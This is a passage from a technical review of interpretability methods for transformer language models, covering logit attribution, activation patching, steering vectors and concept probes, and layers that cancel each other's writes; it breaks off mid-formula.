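Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a contribution to one logit means little without a comparison. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, subtract the average row of the unembedding matrix from $U_t$ to measure how much a write raises the token's logit relative to the average logit. To compare two tokens, they subtract the other token's row instead. If a write adds 5 to the logits of both "Rome" and "Milan" and nothing to most others, its credit for "Rome" is about 5 relative to the average and zero relative to "Milan".

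Holding the divisor $r$ at its value from the run keeps the split exact, but the split doesn't predict what would happen if a component were removed. Suppose two tokens score 6 and 4 before the division and $r$ is 2, so their logits are 3 and 2. If a component writes a long vector at right angles to both tokens' directions, it contributes nothing to either logit. But removing it could lower $r$ to 1, which would double the logits to 6 and 4.

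This also happens in real models. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, removed components from GPT-2 and compared the actual drop in the predicted token's logit with the drop forecast by attribution. The ratio was negative, so the logit tended to rise when attribution had forecast a fall. He therefore measures damage by the margin, which is the token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. Any amount added to every logit cancels out. A smaller divisor still enlarges the margin, from 1 to 2 in the example above, but can't change which token has the higher logit.

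### Net and absolute totals

Suppose four writes contribute to a probe's score. Their contributions add up to 3, and the absolute values of those contributions add up to 7. A researcher can express each contribution as a share of either total.

| Write | Contribution | Share of net total | Share of absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | +0.5 | 17% | 7% |
| Head A | +3 | 100% | 43% |
| Head B | −2 | −67% | 29% |
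| Feed-forward layer | +1.5 | 50% | 21% |

Head A's share is 100% or 43% for the same model, depending on the denominator. Head A accounts for 100% of the net sum because the other three contributions happen to cancel out, even though head A didn't act alone. The 43% is its share of the sum of absolute contributions, which includes the size of head B's contribution against the concept.

The choice of total also affects how many components seem to matter. When the components are ranked by size, head A alone reaches 90% of the net total, but it takes head A, head B and the feed-forward layer to reach 90% of the absolute total.

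Shares of the net total become unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If head B contributed −4.9, the score would be 0.1 and head A's share would be 3,000%. Chen and colleagues prevent this by keeping the divisor at or above 80% of the absolute total. In the table's example, they would divide by 5.6 and give head A 54%, but the shares would no longer add up to 100%.

### Dozens of components or thousands

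In September 2026, Oskin showed how much this choice matters in a real model. He trained a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and examined 115 of its predictions, each with a probability of at least 0.3. He counted each feed-forward unit and each attention channel as a component. An attention channel is one of the 64 numbers in a head's weighted average of value vectors. Each channel, like each unit, multiplies a fixed output vector. The model has 46,080 such components.

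For each prediction, Oskin ranked the components by their contribution to the predicted token's logit and counted how many it took to reach 90% of the total. The median count was 53 for the net total, 23,971 for the absolute total, and 11,974 for the total of positive contributions only. According to Oskin, researchers commonly use the absolute and positive-only totals.

He found a similar gap in twelve public models, whose net counts ranged from 31 to 330 and absolute counts from 3,291 to 210,394. The table lists six of these models.

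| Model | Parameters | Components, net | Components, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 125 million | 31 | 3,291 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 81 | 21,390 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 208 | 66,695 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 162 | 122,212 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 191 | 210,394 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 330 | 194,783 |

The counts differ so much because most contributions cancel. In the 12-layer model, the contributions against the predicted token added up to about 20 times the net total. For example, if the net total is 10, components push the logit up by 210 and down by 200. The net count adds the largest positive contributions until they reach 9, then leaves out the remaining 201 of upward push as if the 200 of downward push cancelled it.

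Much of this cancelling could be accidental. Output vectors are rarely at exact right angles to a token's direction, so even components unrelated to the token contribute a little. If 10,000 components each contributed 0.01 with a random sign, the absolute total would be 100, but the net total would typically be only about 1. A count based on the absolute total would therefore consist mostly of these accidental contributions.

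Oskin attributes the cancelling mass to carrying information between layers and keeping the stream organised. In support, he fitted a fixed linear map from the stream before a layer to the stream after it, which accounted for 74% of what a typical layer adds. That figure compares lengths, and by squared length, the usual measure of explained variance, it is about 55%. The map's output predicted the right token by itself in a quarter of cases, so it isn't pure overhead.

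The net count is also biased low, because it takes the largest contributions first and so finds the smallest set of components that adds up to 90% of the net total. Many larger sets of weaker contributions add up to the same amount, and the arithmetic can't be used to determine which positive contributions the negative ones cancelled. The median of 53 is therefore a lower limit on how many contributions it takes to reach 90%, and the other components may still matter. The median also depends on the unit of counting. Counting whole heads instead of channels lowered it to 24 and raised attention's share of the set from 27% to 45%.

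### Necessary and sufficient components

Oskin also tested whether the components with the largest contributions affect the prediction. He removed the highest-ranked ones at the position of the prediction and ran the model again. Removing the top 128 changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 at random changed at most 5%. He had to remove a median of 13 top-ranked components to change a prediction, excluding predictions that no such removal changed.

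Attribution predicted less well how far the logit would fall. The logit fell by only 42–50% of the sum of the removed contributions. Oskin explains this shortfall by self-repair, in which later components change what they write to make up for the loss. For single components, the correlation between credit and the drop in the logit was 0.60. Removing a component with less than 5% of the credit caused a drop of about a third of a logit, and removing one with more than 15% caused a drop of over two logits.

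Direct attribution also favours late layers, because it gives a component no credit for influencing later components. The later half of the model's layers had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half. But removing the top 16 components from the earlier half changed nearly as many predictions (29%) as removing the top 16 from the later half (32%).

To test sufficiency, he kept a small set of components at one position, set all the others there to zero and let the model run. He searched for the smallest set that still gave the same token:

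1. He started with the components whose removal had changed the prediction.
2. If the token didn't come back, he found the member of the set that had lost most of its contribution and added the components that normally supply its input. He repeated this until the token came back.
3. He then removed every member that the set could do without.

The median size was eight components. Eight random components never gave the right token, and the eight with the largest contributions did so in only 7% of cases. This low rate is a reason for caution about direct attribution, since ranking components by contribution leaves out those that matter only through their effect on other components.

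The eight-component result is less complete than it sounds. It comes from a search over 150 predictions, but excludes the 12% in which the embedding alone gave the token and those for which the search failed. The search also used the known answer at every step, so it couldn't have predicted the token in advance. All components stayed active at earlier positions, so the attention channels in the set could use everything the full model had computed there. The sets weren't unique either. When Oskin started the search from random components, a fifth of the resulting sets shared no components with the original ones.

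The paper has a single author, and most of its tests use the small model he trained. The sufficiency search on the twelve public models found sets with typical sizes of 2 to 16 components, which makes the result less likely to be specific to one model. Other researchers still need to replicate it.

### Following the credit further back

Direct attribution credits a concept only to the last component that wrote it. In the Colosseum example, it credits "Rome" in the stream at "of" entirely to the head in layer 18. The feed-forward layer that supplied the city gets no credit because it wrote at a different position.

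A researcher can go one step further by holding the head's attention weights fixed. The head reads a sum of writes at each source position $j$, so its contribution splits again:

$$w \cdot a_i^{h} = \sum_{j \le i} \sum_{c} \alpha_{ij}\, \left(w^{\top} W_O W_V\right) c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is each write at position $j$ before the head's layer. The formula leaves out the normalisation of the head's input, which researchers again hold fixed. The vector $w^{\top} W_O W_V$ acts as a new probe at the source position, and in this example it gives a large score to the feed-forward write at "Colosseum".

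This explains what the head copied but not why it attended to "Colosseum", so Chen and colleagues also trace the queries and keys. If either the query or the key is held fixed, the attention score is linear in the residual stream that produces the other, so the score can also be split into contributions from each write. At every head, they divide the credit equally among the query, the key and the value. This split is a convention, because the architecture doesn't determine how to weigh the choice of position against the content found there.

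Chen and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with prompts like the one about John and Mary. Earlier researchers had intervened on single connections between components and found that certain heads suppress the repeated name by changing the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. When Chen and colleagues traced the queries of the copying heads, the suppressing heads appeared every time, with a median rank of first among earlier heads. When they traced the keys, the same heads appeared only 48% of the time, with a median rank of tenth. The method therefore recovered both the connection and its route through the queries.

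Components in the first layer also got a lot of credit, but this had little to do with the task. Chen and colleagues compared these prompts with similar ones in which no name was repeated. Without the repeated name, the components that earlier research had identified in layers 2 to 6, counting from zero, appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often. The frequency for the first layer's components hardly changed. They seem to act as a constant offset, which could be seen only by comparing matched prompts.

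### Tracing a probe's score through features

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trace the score of a concept probe back through transcoder features. Attribution graphs usually explain why a model predicts a particular token, so they can miss a concept that the model represents but doesn't express. A model may recognise the insult in a harassment report, for example, and then predict the harmless word "removed". Their method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, works as follows:

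1. They estimate a concept's direction as Henry did, from the difference in average streams at the last token.
2. They replace the feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer and helps to predict the feed-forward outputs of that layer and later ones.
3. As in other attribution graphs, they hold the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed, which makes the features' direct effects linear.
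4. Starting from the probe's score, they trace these effects backwards and keep the features that account for 80% of the total.

They built a second graph for the next token of the same prompt and compared it with the probe's graph. Some features appeared only in the probe's graph, some only in the token's graph, and some in both. They ablated each group in turn on 50 prompts per concept. The table gives the average probe score and how often the top next token changed.

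| Model and concept | Score before | Score without probe-only features | Token changed | Score without token-only features | Token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | 102.52 | 41.28 | 0% | 101.82 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 28.31 | −12.11 | 0% | 28.70 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B, reasoning | −21.44 | −16.39 | 0% | −20.91 | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B, truthfulness | 41.87 | 29.84 | 25% | 41.84 | 100% |
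| Llama 3.2 1B, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0% | 0.43 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sentiment | −0.47 | 2.40 | 0% | −0.48 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, reasoning | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0% | 0.57 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0% | 0.09 | 100% |

This pattern is a double dissociation, meaning that removing one group of features changes the probe's score but not the token, and removing the other does the reverse. It is clearest for toxicity in Gemma, where removing about 190 probe-only features lowered the score by 60% without changing the top token on any prompt.

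Truthfulness fits the pattern less well. In Gemma, removing the probe-only features lowered the score by only 29% and changed the token in a quarter of cases. Removing the features that the two graphs shared lowered the score by 93% and changed the token in 67% of cases, so the model seems to represent truthfulness largely with features that also affect its output. The Llama result is very weak evidence about truthfulness, because the probe was right only 55.2% of the time, barely better than guessing, and its graph had only about 11 probe-only features.

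Two other rows are hard to interpret. The reasoning probe in Gemma gave negative scores on every test prompt, so it is unclear what it was detecting. Palit and colleagues describe the effect on sentiment in Llama as a reduction in the score's size, but the score went from −0.47 to +2.40, changing sign and growing about fivefold in magnitude.

The dissociation also results partly from how Palit and colleagues chose the features. Features outside the probe's graph by definition have little estimated effect on the probe, so removing them should barely change its score if the attribution is accurate. Features that write only after the probe's layer can't affect the score at all. The experiment is good evidence that the graphs identify features with real effects, but weaker evidence that concepts and outputs use separate mechanisms, because many features were shared and, in Gemma, removing the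 shared features had large effects on both. The comparison also didn't include random groups of features of the same size.

The features can show what a probe has learned. Of two first-layer features that strongly affected the toxicity score, one responds to insults about intelligence and the other to expletives and slurs. Palit and colleagues had trained the probe on pairs of toxic and polite sentences with the same topic so that it couldn't rely on topical keywords, but it could still rely on the rude words that distinguish the sentences in each pair. Similarly, one of the main features for truthfulness responds to place names, and many of the false statements in the training data put a city in the wrong country.

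The graphs miss some of what attention does because they represent only the feed-forward layers as features. An effect can pass through a head on its way to the probe, but the head isn't a node. The attention weights are also held fixed, so the graph can't show why a head attended to one word instead of another. Suppose a probe detects whether a name has occurred before. The crucial step is the match between a query and a key, but the graph would credit whatever the head then copied from the earlier name. The multitoken transcoders of Jermyn and colleagues would add the heads' writes as features but wouldn't explain this match.

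A cross-layer transcoder can also obscure which layer computed an output. If a feature from layer 3 predicts part of layer 10's output, the graph attributes that part to layer 3, even though in the model the units of layer 10 computed it, perhaps from a signal that layer 3 wrote to the stream. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that a concept the transcoder missed or merged with another can't appear correctly in the graph.

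### Which components could have written it

A component can contribute to a concept only if it can write in a direction that something reads. Wang used the weights alone to measure this for every pair of an earlier and a later component. For a writer with output matrix $W$ and a reader with input matrix $R$, the coupling coefficient is

$$C = \frac{\lVert R\,W \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

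where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It ranges from 0 to 1, and for two feed-forward units it is the cosine between the output vector of one and the input vector of the other, ignoring the sign. A linear probe also reads a single direction, so the same formula can list the components able to write to it, though not those that do so on a given text.

If the writer and reader pointed in random directions, $C^2$ would average $1/d$, which in GPT-2 small corresponds to a cosine of about 0.036. Wang found 140,927 pairs with a cosine of 0.2 or more among the 620 million pairs of units in that model, whereas chance would produce about 14. Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 also tended to be active together on ordinary text, with a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

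In each of seven models, the alignment of 70% to 89% of head pairs differed from chance by more than two standard deviations, but many of these pairs were less aligned than chance. In GPT-2 small, measured by what the later head copies from the earlier head's output, 65% of pairs were less aligned than chance and only 25% were more aligned. Most heads therefore seem to use little of what earlier heads write, at least in the content they pass on. This below-chance alignment was absent at the start of training and developed after the strong connections did.

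The map can also reveal contributors that tests of single heads overlook. Ablating the group of 30 heads removed 94.7% of GPT-2 small's ability to copy a pattern, while ablating random groups of 30 heads from the same layers removed a median of 1.9%. Five heads in the group were induction heads that Wang had identified by their behaviour, and ablating only those removed 60.8%. Each of the other 25 had almost no effect when ablated alone, so a researcher testing single heads would probably have dismissed them.

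Wang then looked for directions shared by many heads and the embedding and unembedding matrices, and chose two that are closely tied to a token's position. Deleting them from the stream at every layer removed 82–96% of the copying ability in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. But the deletion also made ordinary text harder to predict. In Pythia 6.9B, the loss rose by 8.6, so the typical probability of the right token fell about 5,400-fold. A model this damaged can hardly predict anything, so its failure to copy doesn't show that the two directions are specific to copying. The result is more informative for GPT-2 small, where the loss rose by 1.6, though that is still about a fivefold fall in the typical probability.

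## Where does changing a vector change behaviour most?

Replacing the residual stream usually changes a model's behaviour more than replacing an attention or feed-forward output, largely because the stream contains both. When researchers steer a model by adding a vector, the result depends more on the vector and the layer than on which of the three they add it to.

Researchers need experiments that change vectors because a model can carry information without using it much. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) give a likely example from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 36 layers. They put errors into chains of mathematical reasoning and trained a probe to detect how errors had accumulated. The probe was right 95% of the time, but the errors barely affected the model's confidence in its output.

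### Restoring a vector or corrupting it

Activation patching can go in either direction between two prompts with different answers, called the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts a vector from the clean run. Noising does the reverse. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to look for facts, is a form of denoising.

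Let $y$ be the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measure the effect of a patch as

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}}, \qquad \text{Disruption} = \frac{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{patched}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The first formula is for denoising and the second for noising. If $y$ is 3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and a patch in the corrupted run raises it to 1, the recovery is 0.5.

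Denoising tests whether one vector is enough to restore the answer when everything else comes from the wrong prompt. Noising tests whether the model still gives the answer without that vector. The two tests can give opposite results, as the table shows for a simplified model in which the answer depends on two heads, A and B.

| How the answer depends on the heads | Recovery from restoring A | Disruption from corrupting A |
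|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 1 | 0 |
| The answer needs both heads | 0 | 1 |
| Each head supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A researcher would miss head A in the first case by using only noising, and in the second by using only denoising.

### The stream's built-in advantage

The residual stream adds together the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, so patching it after layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B replaces the sum of 33 vectors (the embedding, 16 attention outputs and 16 feed-forward outputs), whereas patching a single attention or feed-forward output replaces only one vector.

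At the last token, the stream after the final layer determines the logits, so replacing it there gives a recovery of exactly 1 for any concept in any model. Replacing the stream at every position does the same at any layer, because everything downstream then runs as it did on the other prompt. A high score for the stream in a late layer is therefore expected. Where the score rises is more informative, because the stream before a layer and the stream after it differ only by what that layer added.

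### Choosing between short-term and long-term options

Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched all three kinds of vector to find out how a model chooses between short-term and long-term options. In a typical prompt, the options were $20,000 in 6 months or $500,000 in 10 years, and the model had to pick the better investment over a stated period, such as 8 months.

They first estimated the effects from gradients, which is much cheaper than making every patch. In these estimates, individual stream vectors scored up to about 500, roughly ten times as much as attention or feed-forward outputs. The researchers attribute this to the cumulative nature of the stream, and the algebra supports them. Let $g$ be the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the stream just after attention in layer $\ell$, and let $\delta$ mark the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. The estimated effect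 of replacing the stream at that point is

$$g \cdot \delta\tilde{x}^{\ell} = g \cdot \delta x^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} g \cdot \delta a^{k} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell-1} g \cdot \delta m^{k}$$

The gradient with respect to the attention output $a^{\ell}$ is also $g$, because the layer adds that output to the stream. The estimate for the attention output is therefore one term of the estimate for the stream. The other terms can make the stream's score larger, although terms can also cancel, so a larger score is no evidence that the stream contains something about time that the layers' outputs lack.

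Actual patches on 71 pairs of prompts showed a smaller gap. Restoring the stream at the last token before the choice recovered little before about layer 19 (counting from zero) and nearly everything by layer 24. Among single outputs, the attention output of layer 24 had the largest effect, with a disruption of about 0.56, followed by the attention output of layer 21 (about 0.31) and the feed-forward outputs of layers 35 (about 0.27) and 31 (about 0.24). This comparison was still uneven, because the researchers replaced single outputs at all token positions but the stream at only one.

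For the leading attention outputs, disruption was much larger than recovery. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, but it looks more like the answer needs several outputs together. If the model had spare copies of the information, corrupting one would do little and restoring one would do a lot.

A second experiment allows a fairer comparison because it patched all three kinds of vector at the same token. The model classified goals as short-term or long-term. Each of the 160 pairs contrasted two similar goals, such as "cook a warm dinner for the family" and "become a top chef in the city". When the right answer was "short", restoring the stream entering layer 27 at the last token recovered 84% of the model's preference. The best attention output, from layer 24, recovered 31%, and the best feed-forward output, from layer 27, recovered 13%. Attention layers therefore contributed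 more to the decision at this token than feed-forward layers did.

The ranking changed when the researchers replaced each output at all 34 tokens. Feed-forward layers 8 to 11 and 18 now had some of the strongest effects, although layers 8 to 11 had shown no clear effect at the last token. This suggests that feed-forward layers process the words that describe the goal, and attention then carries the result to the end of the prompt. Patches to the residual stream support this, since they worked at the goal's words in the first 20 layers, at the words "short-term or long-term" in layers 12 to 26, and at the last token from layer 20. The most effective layer to change therefore depends on the token position.

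These results come from one model. The 160 pairs include only goals that the model classified correctly, and 46% of the long-term goals involve a career or mastering a skill. Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the components may respond to words about achievement as well as to time.

### Steering heads, queries and values

In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector instead of copying one from another run, which removes the stream's built-in advantage. Adding a vector to the attention output has the same effect as adding it to the stream just after attention, because the layer adds that output to the stream. Likewise, adding a vector to the feed-forward output is the same as adding it to the stream leaving the layer. (Models like Gemma 2 are an exception, since they normalise each output before adding it to the stream.) If steering works better at one of these places,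 researchers must have used a different vector, strength or number of layers there.

The most common steering vector is a concept direction computed as the difference between two average activations, measured at the place where researchers then add the vector. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison by Im and Li, who steered attention and feed-forward outputs both before and after their addition to the residual stream. Steering after the addition generally worked better. Adding the same vector at either place has the same effect, so the likely reason is that an average taken from the stream also includes what earlier layers wrote about the concept.

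Inference-Time Intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make models more truthful, steers selected attention heads:

1. For each head, they train a linear probe to predict the concept from the head's weighted average of value vectors.
2. They rank the heads by the probe's accuracy on validation data and keep the best ones.
3. While the model generates text, they add a fixed vector along the concept's direction to the output of each chosen head.

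Steering only the heads with the most accurate probes worked better than steering all of them, so probes can help to choose where to intervene. The output matrix combines the shifts to a layer's heads into a single fixed vector, which is added to the residual stream. The method therefore differs from steering the stream itself mainly in how it builds the vector and in spreading the change over many layers.

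Torop and colleagues go further inside the heads and steer their queries, their values or both. Suppose they add $s_q u_q$ to a head's queries and $s_v u_v$ to its values, where $u$ is a steering vector and $s$ its strength. Leaving out the output matrix and the encoding of position, the head's output becomes

$$\sum_{j} \alpha'_{ij}\, v_j + s_v u_v, \qquad \frac{\alpha'_{ij}}{\alpha'_{ik}} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{ik}} \exp\!\left(\frac{s_q\, u_q \cdot (k_j - k_k)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

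where $k_j$ and $k_k$ are the keys of two tokens and $d_h$ is the width of the head. The value vector passes straight into the output, as any constant part of the values does. Steering the values is therefore equivalent to steering the head's output with a different vector. Steering the queries changes where the head attends. If two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and the exponent is 1, their weights become 0.73 and 0.27. Adding the same vector to every key would have no effect, because it would raise all of a query's scores equally.

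The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with datasets on truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction). They first tested each head with a simple linear classifier, which detected the concepts with high accuracy in a larger share of queries and values than of head outputs. They then steered the models, and their method came first in 13 of 16 experiments, scoring up to 19.1% above the runner-up. The baselines included steering head outputs and layer outputs. The method has three variants (queries, values and both), so it had more chances to come first than a single baseline.

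A head computes its queries and values from the stream, so they can't contain information that the stream lacks. These results therefore don't show that the concepts reside more in queries and values than in the stream. One advantage of the method is that it sets the steering strengths for queries and values separately, whereas steering the input to attention changes both in a fixed proportion.

Query steering also has side effects. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that attention normally concentrates on a few tokens. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of a head's attention. Query steering moved attention away from these tokens, more so at higher strengths, and the models became worse at unrelated tasks. When the researchers removed from the steering vector all the main directions in which keys vary, performance on those tasks recovered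 but the steering mostly stopped working. When they instead removed only the components that moved attention from those few tokens to the rest, they cut the loss on other tasks by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the steering effect.

### Vectors trained for one layer

An average difference might be a poor steering vector for some layers, which would make those layers look less important than they are. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, avoided this by using reinforcement learning to train a separate vector for each layer. They added the vector to the residual stream leaving that layer and adjusted nothing else in the model, rewarding correct answers to maths problems. They tested this on six maths benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors at many layers achieved a substantial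 part of the gain from training the whole model.

Even the last layer's vector closed more than half of that gap in Qwen, although only the readout comes after it. It mainly made "To" more likely as the first token of the answer. Simply adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. In Llama, the last layer's vector helped less and mainly made "Step" more likely as the first token. A large change in behaviour can therefore come from a layer where the vector does little more than improve the first token.

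The vector for the second-to-last layer worked better, and it passes through one more layer before the readout. To find out which part of that layer mattered, Sinii and colleagues added the same vector at later points:

- Adding it after the last layer's attention, so that only the feed-forward layer and the readout could respond, kept over half of the gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama.
- Adding it after the whole last layer reduced the gain to about that of the last layer's own vector.

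In Qwen, the rest of the gain came through the values of a single head. As with Torop and colleagues' value steering, the head only turned the steering vector into another fixed vector. The researchers then trained a new vector for the point just after attention. It performed as well as the original, with a mean accuracy of 38.8%, so the steering largely bypassed attention.

The evidence for Llama is less clear. No single head accounted for the rest of the gain, so several heads may have responded together. But a vector trained to be added after attention again did as well as the original, and Sinii and colleagues do not settle what role attention plays. Both tests cover only the attention in the last layer, and a vector added in the middle of the model can affect many more attention layers.

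The researchers also tracked how each vector changed the residual stream in later layers. This change was soon almost at right angles to the vectors trained for those layers. An earlier vector can therefore produce gains similar to a later one's without changing the stream in the same direction.

### Why the best layer for steering can differ from the best layer for a probe

In the study of temporal preference, a probe on the stream was most accurate at layer 26, where it distinguished short-term from long-term choices 99.2% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues took a steering vector from that layer and added it at each layer from 19 to 27. Their score was the average log-probability of long-term completions minus that of short-term ones. It was 0.17 without steering. At a steering strength of 20, it rose to between 0.68 and 0.72 at layers 19 to 22, but only to 0.40 at layer 26. The highest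 score was 1.39, at layer 22 with a strength of 50, which made the odds of the long-term completion about 3.4 times as high as without steering.

The difference also appeared in open-ended answers, which another language model rated from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). At a strength of 50, steering towards the short term lowered the average rating by 5.7 points at layer 19 and by 0.1 at layer 26.

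As a simplified example, suppose that layers 20 to 24 each read a concept's direction and push the answer by one unit in response. A vector added after layer 19 reaches all five layers and moves the answer by five units. A vector added after layer 22 reaches two layers and moves it by two, and one added after layer 26 reaches none. A probe at layer 26 can still be the most accurate, because the stream there contains everything the five layers have written about the concept. By then, the model may already have used the information, as with "Rome" at the position of "Colosseum" after layer 18.

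Steering can also work at a layer where the model hasn't yet computed the concept, because the added vector supplies it. The best layer for steering only has to come before the components that respond to the vector. Hase and colleagues found something similar when they edited facts. Their edits succeeded at many layers, regardless of where tracing had its strongest effects.

Part of the advantage of layers 19 to 22 could arise because stream vectors tend to be shorter in earlier layers, so adding a vector of fixed length turns them further. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also didn't steer any layer before 19, and the scores hardly differed between layers 19 and 22, so an earlier layer might work just as well.

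### What a steering vector controls

A steering vector might raise a score without changing the intended concept. Gao, Peng and colleagues (August 2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* using NormBank, a collection of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. They built steering vectors from the residual stream in prompts where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and gave the letters new meanings. A vector that represents "expected" should favour whichever letter now has that meaning, while one that represents "C" should still favour C.

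The table gives the average effects for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each number is the rise in the target's log-likelihood relative to the alternative, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the intended meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
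| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The two explanations predict the same result with the original letters. With every other assignment, the vectors favoured the original letters more than the intended meanings, and in two cases they pushed the model away from the intended meaning.

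The effect on letters also depended on the layer. Gao and colleagues gave the vectors the same length at four depths and measured how much the difference in probability between two answers changed. They report the effect on letters and how far it exceeds the effect on meanings. The last column shows the effect on meanings, calculated by subtracting the second figure from the first.

| Depth in the model | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the intended meanings |
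|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.065 | 0.126 |
| 62.5% | 0.130 | 0.032 |
| 75% | 0.215 | −0.021 |
| 87.5% | 0.160 | −0.048 |

Steering halfway through the models changed the meaning more than the letter, while steering in later layers mostly changed the letter. A study that used the same letters throughout could therefore choose a late layer because steering there favours a particular letter.

The researchers also found the few directions to which the choice between letters was most sensitive. These directions made up only 15.4% of the steering vectors' squared length, but by themselves they produced 96.3% of the effect on letters. When the researchers built the vectors at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the answer options, the effect on letters fell from 0.218 to 0.004.

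Steering attention heads with a method modelled on Inference-Time Intervention also favoured letters over meanings in all three models that the researchers kept for this test. But in a larger test that also varied the symbols and the order of the options, Qwen2.5 followed the meanings more than the letters. On a dataset of moral judgements about everyday actions, steering followed the meanings more closely under all five new assignments.

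A steering vector can also affect multiple-choice answers and open-ended text differently. Gao and colleagues tested published steering vectors on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but didn't make the models refuse more in open-ended answers. The vector for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, made open-ended answers more sycophantic but slightly lowered the multiple-choice score. The layer with the best multiple-choice score may therefore not be the best layer for steering open-ended text.

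## Why is a concept rarely the work of one component?

Later components can cancel part of what an earlier component writes, compensate when it is missing, or carry it to another position. So even if a component writes a concept, or ablating that component changes the answer, it may not be solely responsible for the concept. Some interventions also produce effects that never occur in a normal run, and two reasonable methods can pick different components for the same task.

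### Layers that cancel the previous layer

Layers partly cancel each other's outputs even without intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) added the attention and feed-forward outputs of each layer to get its total write, $c^{\ell} = a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$. They calculated the cosine similarity between the writes of every pair of layers, averaged over about 100,000 tokens.

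The similarities between adjacent layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. They would have been zero or positive if layers only added new content or reinforced what was there, as they mostly were for layers further apart. The pattern appeared in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2) and was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. It was absent from GPT-2 and Phi, possibly because those architectures include dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

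Chance can't explain a cosine of −0.2, because the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of only about 0.016. But the cancellation is far from complete. If two adjacent writes have the same length and a cosine of −0.2, the second removes 20% of the first, and the part of the second that does this makes up only 4% of its squared length.

Two layers could also oppose each other without either responding to the other, for example if each wrote a constant vector and the two vectors pointed in opposite directions. To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied a layer's write by factors from 0 to 2 in the input to the next layer. The next layer's opposition to that write increased almost linearly with the factor. When they removed the write, the next layer's output pointed partly in the direction of the missing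 write, most strongly in early layers. They caution that such extreme changes put the model in states it doesn't reach in normal use.

Feed-forward layers seem to make most of the corrections. Their outputs pointed partly against the previous layer's feed-forward output and against the attention output just before them, while the attention outputs of different layers tended to point the same way. The researchers counted a correction whenever the cosine was below −0.1. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 31 pairs of adjacent layers, a line break had 12.4 corrections on average and the word "sustainability" had 7.6. But attention probably helps determine what to correct, because every additional 1,000 tokens of context came with about one more correction per token, and a feed-forward layer can get information about that context only through attention.

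The pattern is learned during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through, but it had appeared by 21% and then grew stronger.

The correction is also selective. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the next layer's write with respect to the stream it receives. Adding a small vector $q$ to that stream changes the write by about $Jq$, so the stream afterwards contains $q + Jq$. For a direction $q$ of length 1, the number

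$$\lambda = q \cdot Jq$$

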